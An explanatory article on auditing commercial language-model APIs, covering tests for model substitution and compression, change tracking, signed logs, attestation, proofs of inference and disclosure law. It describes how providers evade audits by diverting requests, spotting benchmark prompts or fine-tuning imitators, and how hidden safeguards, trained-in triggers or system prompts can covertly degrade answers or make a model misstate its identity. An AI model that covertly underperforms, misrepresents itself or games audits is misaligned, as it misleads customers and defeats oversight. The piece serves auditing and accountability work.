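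To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, the auditor ignores where the answers came from and tries every way of splitting the eight into two groups of four. Four of the 70 possible splits give a distance of at least 1.125, so the probability is 4/70, or about 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. A real test has far too many splits to try them all, so a computer shuffles the answers at random, perhaps a thousand times.

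In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against compressed and watermarked versions of the models. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the gaps were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company disclosed that it used quantisation, so the test may miss light compression. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

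A large distance doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between an endpoint's distance from another version of the model and the difference in their accuracy. An endpoint can fail the test because it adds a harmless instruction, or pass despite being slightly worse at a single kind of task.

In the simulations, fine-tuning a model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, enough for the test to detect. If a vendor retrains the weights for everyone, an auditor may therefore detect the change with prompts on any subject. But if the server applies extra weights only to flagged requests, the Wikipedia answers would stay the same.

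### What a dishonest provider can do about it

A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a compressed model wrote 20% of the answers, the equality test flagged the endpoint hardly more often than it would flag one that served only the real model. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real model.

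Simpler checks did worse. Programs trained to tell language models apart by their writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit version. Asking the model what it is also fails, because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give another name.

Benchmarks often missed the compression because it did little damage. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. So the compression that is hardest to detect may also matter least to most customers, though those with unusual work can't rely on a general-knowledge score.

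Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, made the audit harder to recognise by using ordinary user prompts and sending each one to the endpoint only once. For every prompt, they also generated 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and ordered them by how unusual their tokens were for that model. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. If its answers cluster at one end over many prompts, the endpoint differs from the trusted copy.

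Averaged over all possible shares of diverted requests, this test caught 4-bit versions of three models between 39% and 64% of the time. It caught 8-bit versions of two of them about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate. It caught hidden system prompts meant to remove a model's safety limits 86% to 90% of the time. It was also less sensitive to formatting than the older equality test, which flagged Hugging Face's service every time just because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.

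Honest providers differ in more than spacing. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. A trusted copy calculates how surprising it finds each token *t* in an answer. Let *s* be that surprise, *H* the surprise the copy would expect on average at that point, and σ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is

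*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The auditor picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, which removes most differences that affect all answers equally, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. The claimed model produces few of these under legitimate settings, but a substitute model keeps producing them.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type that Mei and colleagues tried. The two older tests had no power on short answers once Mei and colleagues had adjusted them to accept the same honest variation.

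The test still almost never detected a substitute in long answers when it was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. That is technically a false alarm, but it shows that an outsider can detect added instructions if they affect every request.

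The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of requests an auditor needs as

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests the provider diverts, and *q* is the chance that a diverted answer gives itself away. For a small model in 4-bit form, one prompt with many possible answers had a *q* of 0.42. If the provider diverts 10% of requests, the auditor needs about 72 requests for a 95% chance of catching it. With a more predictable prompt, *q* was 0.06, barely above the false-positive rate of 0.05, so more requests would hardly have helped.

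A determined provider could also train the cheap model to imitate the expensive one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that parameter-efficient fine-tuning can adapt a weak model to pass audits that rely on known patterns in a model's answers. This is easier when the auditor uses a published set of prompts.

### Watching one endpoint for changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed doesn't need a trusted copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token in reply and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages from successive 24-request windows.

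They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open models. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Low-rank adapters were harder to detect because one training step moved the weights only about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The probabilities don't show what caused a change. The cause might be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method also needs an API that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned them. A provider could also recognise one-token requests and treat them differently. In September 2025 OpenAI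 began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. For some inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable, so even at the lowest temperature, rounding differences make the endpoint return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

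The researchers found such inputs on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model.

The methods need different kinds of access and fail in different ways.

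| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the endpoint | What it detects best | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | Text, plus the weights or earlier answers | About 250 | Swapped models and fine-tuning | Diverting a small share of requests |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text and the weights | 100 | Swapped models and hidden system prompts | 8-bit compression |
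| API-TAIL | Text and the weights | 200 | A different model answering 10% of requests | Substituting the model's previous release |
| Probability tracking | Token probabilities | One an hour | Very small changes to the weights | Withholding the probabilities |
| Near-tied tokens | Text at the lowest temperature | 15 per check, after a longer search for suitable inputs | Small changes to the weights | Hiding the model's reasoning |

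### Why closed models are harder

Outsiders don't have Fable 5.2's weights, so the engineer can't run a trusted copy. That rules out the rank test and API-TAIL, leaving her with comparisons over time or between access routes. Cai and colleagues noted in March 2025 that Anthropic's API didn't return token probabilities, which limits her choice of method further.

Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. If a model reasons privately before it answers, its first visible word depends on many earlier random draws, so it no longer reflects one set of token probabilities. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models by their one-token answers, therefore excludes endpoints with compulsory hidden reasoning. The method that uses near-tied tokens failed on two endpoints because the API hid the reasoning.

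Testers can still detect when a reseller isn't serving the model it claims to. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit that uses answers from a reference endpoint instead of the model's weights, and tests it on 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families. *Token Arena* (2026) scores each endpoint by how closely its token probabilities match those of the developer's own API. It classes an endpoint scoring 99.5 or more out of 100 as faithful, and one scoring below 95 as compressed or modified.

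In both cases the developer's service is the standard, so it passes by definition. If Anthropic weakened Claude in the same way on its own API and on Amazon Bedrock, comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. A difference between them wouldn't prove degradation either, because the hardware and default settings may differ. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that providers of the same model differ enough for an auditor to identify which one she is using.

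Comparisons over time need a baseline from before the change. Fable 5 had its hidden safeguard from the day of release, so no clean baseline existed, and ordinary prompts would rarely have triggered the safeguard anyway. The engineer can prepare for later changes by running a fixed set of kernel prompts every week and saving a batch of answers. If a new safeguard starts altering the answers, she can compare them with the earlier ones.

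### Logs and signed records

To find out what happened to a particular request, she needs records from inside the service. Useful records would contain the exact text that reached the model, the version of the weights, each classifier's result and anything the software did in response. An ordinary customer log may hold her prompt and the model's answer, but it wouldn't show an edit made on Anthropic's servers. Some customers lack even that log, because Amazon Bedrock leaves such logging off by default, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

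The provider could digitally sign a record of every answer with a secret key, so it couldn't later deny having made the record. The record might include hashes of the weights and the full prompt. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data is altered. If the engineer knew the standing system prompt, she could compute the prompt's hash herself and check that nobody had added or removed a word.

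She couldn't check the rest, and a dishonest provider could sign a false record. But the signed record would give a court or an auditor a precise statement to compare with the company's internal logs, whereas a user who complains today has only a model name and a press statement.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Customers can use hardware to check some of the provider's claims that they would otherwise have to take on trust. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can then compare the signed hash with the hash of software that outsiders have inspected.

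The protection slows the model a little. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA chip with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. The customer still has to trust the chip maker, and noze reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early design, which they called a "sketch", for attested servers.

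If the chip measures only the file of weights, the attestation will still pass when other software adds a steering vector during the calculation. Outsiders would find the code that adds the vector if the chip measured all the serving software and they could read that software. Even then, a detector on another machine could edit the prompt before it reached the protected chip, so the attestation also has to cover the text the user sent.

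A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the stated output from the stated input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a proof takes seconds at most. Producing one is slow because the provider has to redo the model's arithmetic in a form suited to proofs and account for every intermediate number.

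Proving times have fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that an older system, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter per token of 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, a newer system. If a model uses 20 billion parameters for each token, a 1,000-token answer would take about ten minutes to prove at zkLLM's rate and 11 seconds at FlashProve's.

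However, FlashProve's figure is for a context of 1,024 tokens, and a coding session can be a hundred times longer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs for commercial APIs in which the provider fixes the weights at publication and every later answer refers back to them. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

Weaker guarantees take much less time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the main step for a 7-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds with zkLLM to about 6 milliseconds. The provider commits to the model's intermediate values, then reveals a few of them for checking. The method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different values, which is likely but not cryptographically guaranteed. According to noze, the proof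 a company can show an auditor from a working service is still the log.

### What an auditor inside the company could check

An auditor who has the weights and the logs can rerun a past answer. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the outside tests check only whether answers fit a model's general distribution, without using the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random draws). With the seed and the original prompt, a rerun should reproduce nearly every token, with small rounding effects causing the few differences. A steering vector, an added adapter or an edited prompt would make many tokens differ.

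This makes rare interference much easier to find. The auditor would still have to rerun thousands of random requests to include one affected by a safeguard as rare as June's, but a single clear mismatch is enough to start an investigation. With access to the classifier logs, she could go straight to the flagged requests, run each one with the safeguard on and off, and grade both answers. In June 2026 that would have shown how much the hidden safeguard lowered the quality of the answers users received.

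The table shows which kinds of evidence could rule out each method of weakening the answer to a flagged request. All the methods except the last can leave the base weights as the vendor published or registered them.

| Evidence | Edited prompt | Steering vector | Added adapter | Trigger trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model name | No | No | No | No |
| Attestation of the weights alone | No | No | No | No |
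| Attestation of all serving software | If it covers the user's original text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof of inference | If it covers the user's original text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rerun with the original prompt and seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For the last column, an auditor would have to test the model's behaviour, for example by giving it the same task under different stated purposes. A proof of inference shows only that the provider ran the committed weights correctly, so weights that write slow kernels for rival laboratories or withhold a skill would still pass.

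Inside access has limits too. The company could hide a server or delete logs, and an audit reveals little about a safeguard introduced afterwards. Interviews with staff help because somebody has to build and maintain such a safeguard. An auditor also needs permission to publish what she finds. Otherwise, customers will have to assume that her silence means nothing is wrong, as they now do with the vendor's.

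### What the law requires vendors to disclose

No law covering these companies clearly requires them to tell a professional user that they have weakened a particular answer. Among the state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

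A ban on a type of work would clearly count as a restriction. It is less clear whether a safeguard that allows the work but makes the answers worse would count, and a skill left out of training probably wouldn't. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their own safety frameworks. That prohibition wouldn't cover a false statement about kernel quality.

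New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors may get access that outsiders lack, but they will be checking how a company manages severe risks and will have little reason to examine slow code.

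The EU's AI Act goes further for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give them documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Deliberately weakening answers on certain subjects looks like such a limitation, although no court seems to have ruled on this. The duty doesn't extend to an engineer who only uses the model. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, which could reveal a hidden safeguard.

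Consumer law is broader because it doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the commission treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A lawyer could argue that Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 was deceptive because it left out the hidden safeguard. The lawyer could add that disclosing the safeguard in a passage of the system card doesn't correct a headline claim. Anthropic could reply that it published the passage on the same day and that the safeguard affected very few users.

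The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services is stricter. A service must have the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, given the seller's public statements. The seller can offer less only if it specifically tells the consumer about the shortfall and the consumer separately accepts it. If the seller later makes the service worse in more than a minor way, it must warn the consumer in advance and let them end the contract.

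These European rules protect people who buy for private purposes, so an engineer who writes kernels for her employer can't rely on them. Her employer can ask for similar terms in its contract: a fixed model version, a notice in the response data whenever a safeguard alters an answer, and the right to have an independent auditor rerun disputed requests.
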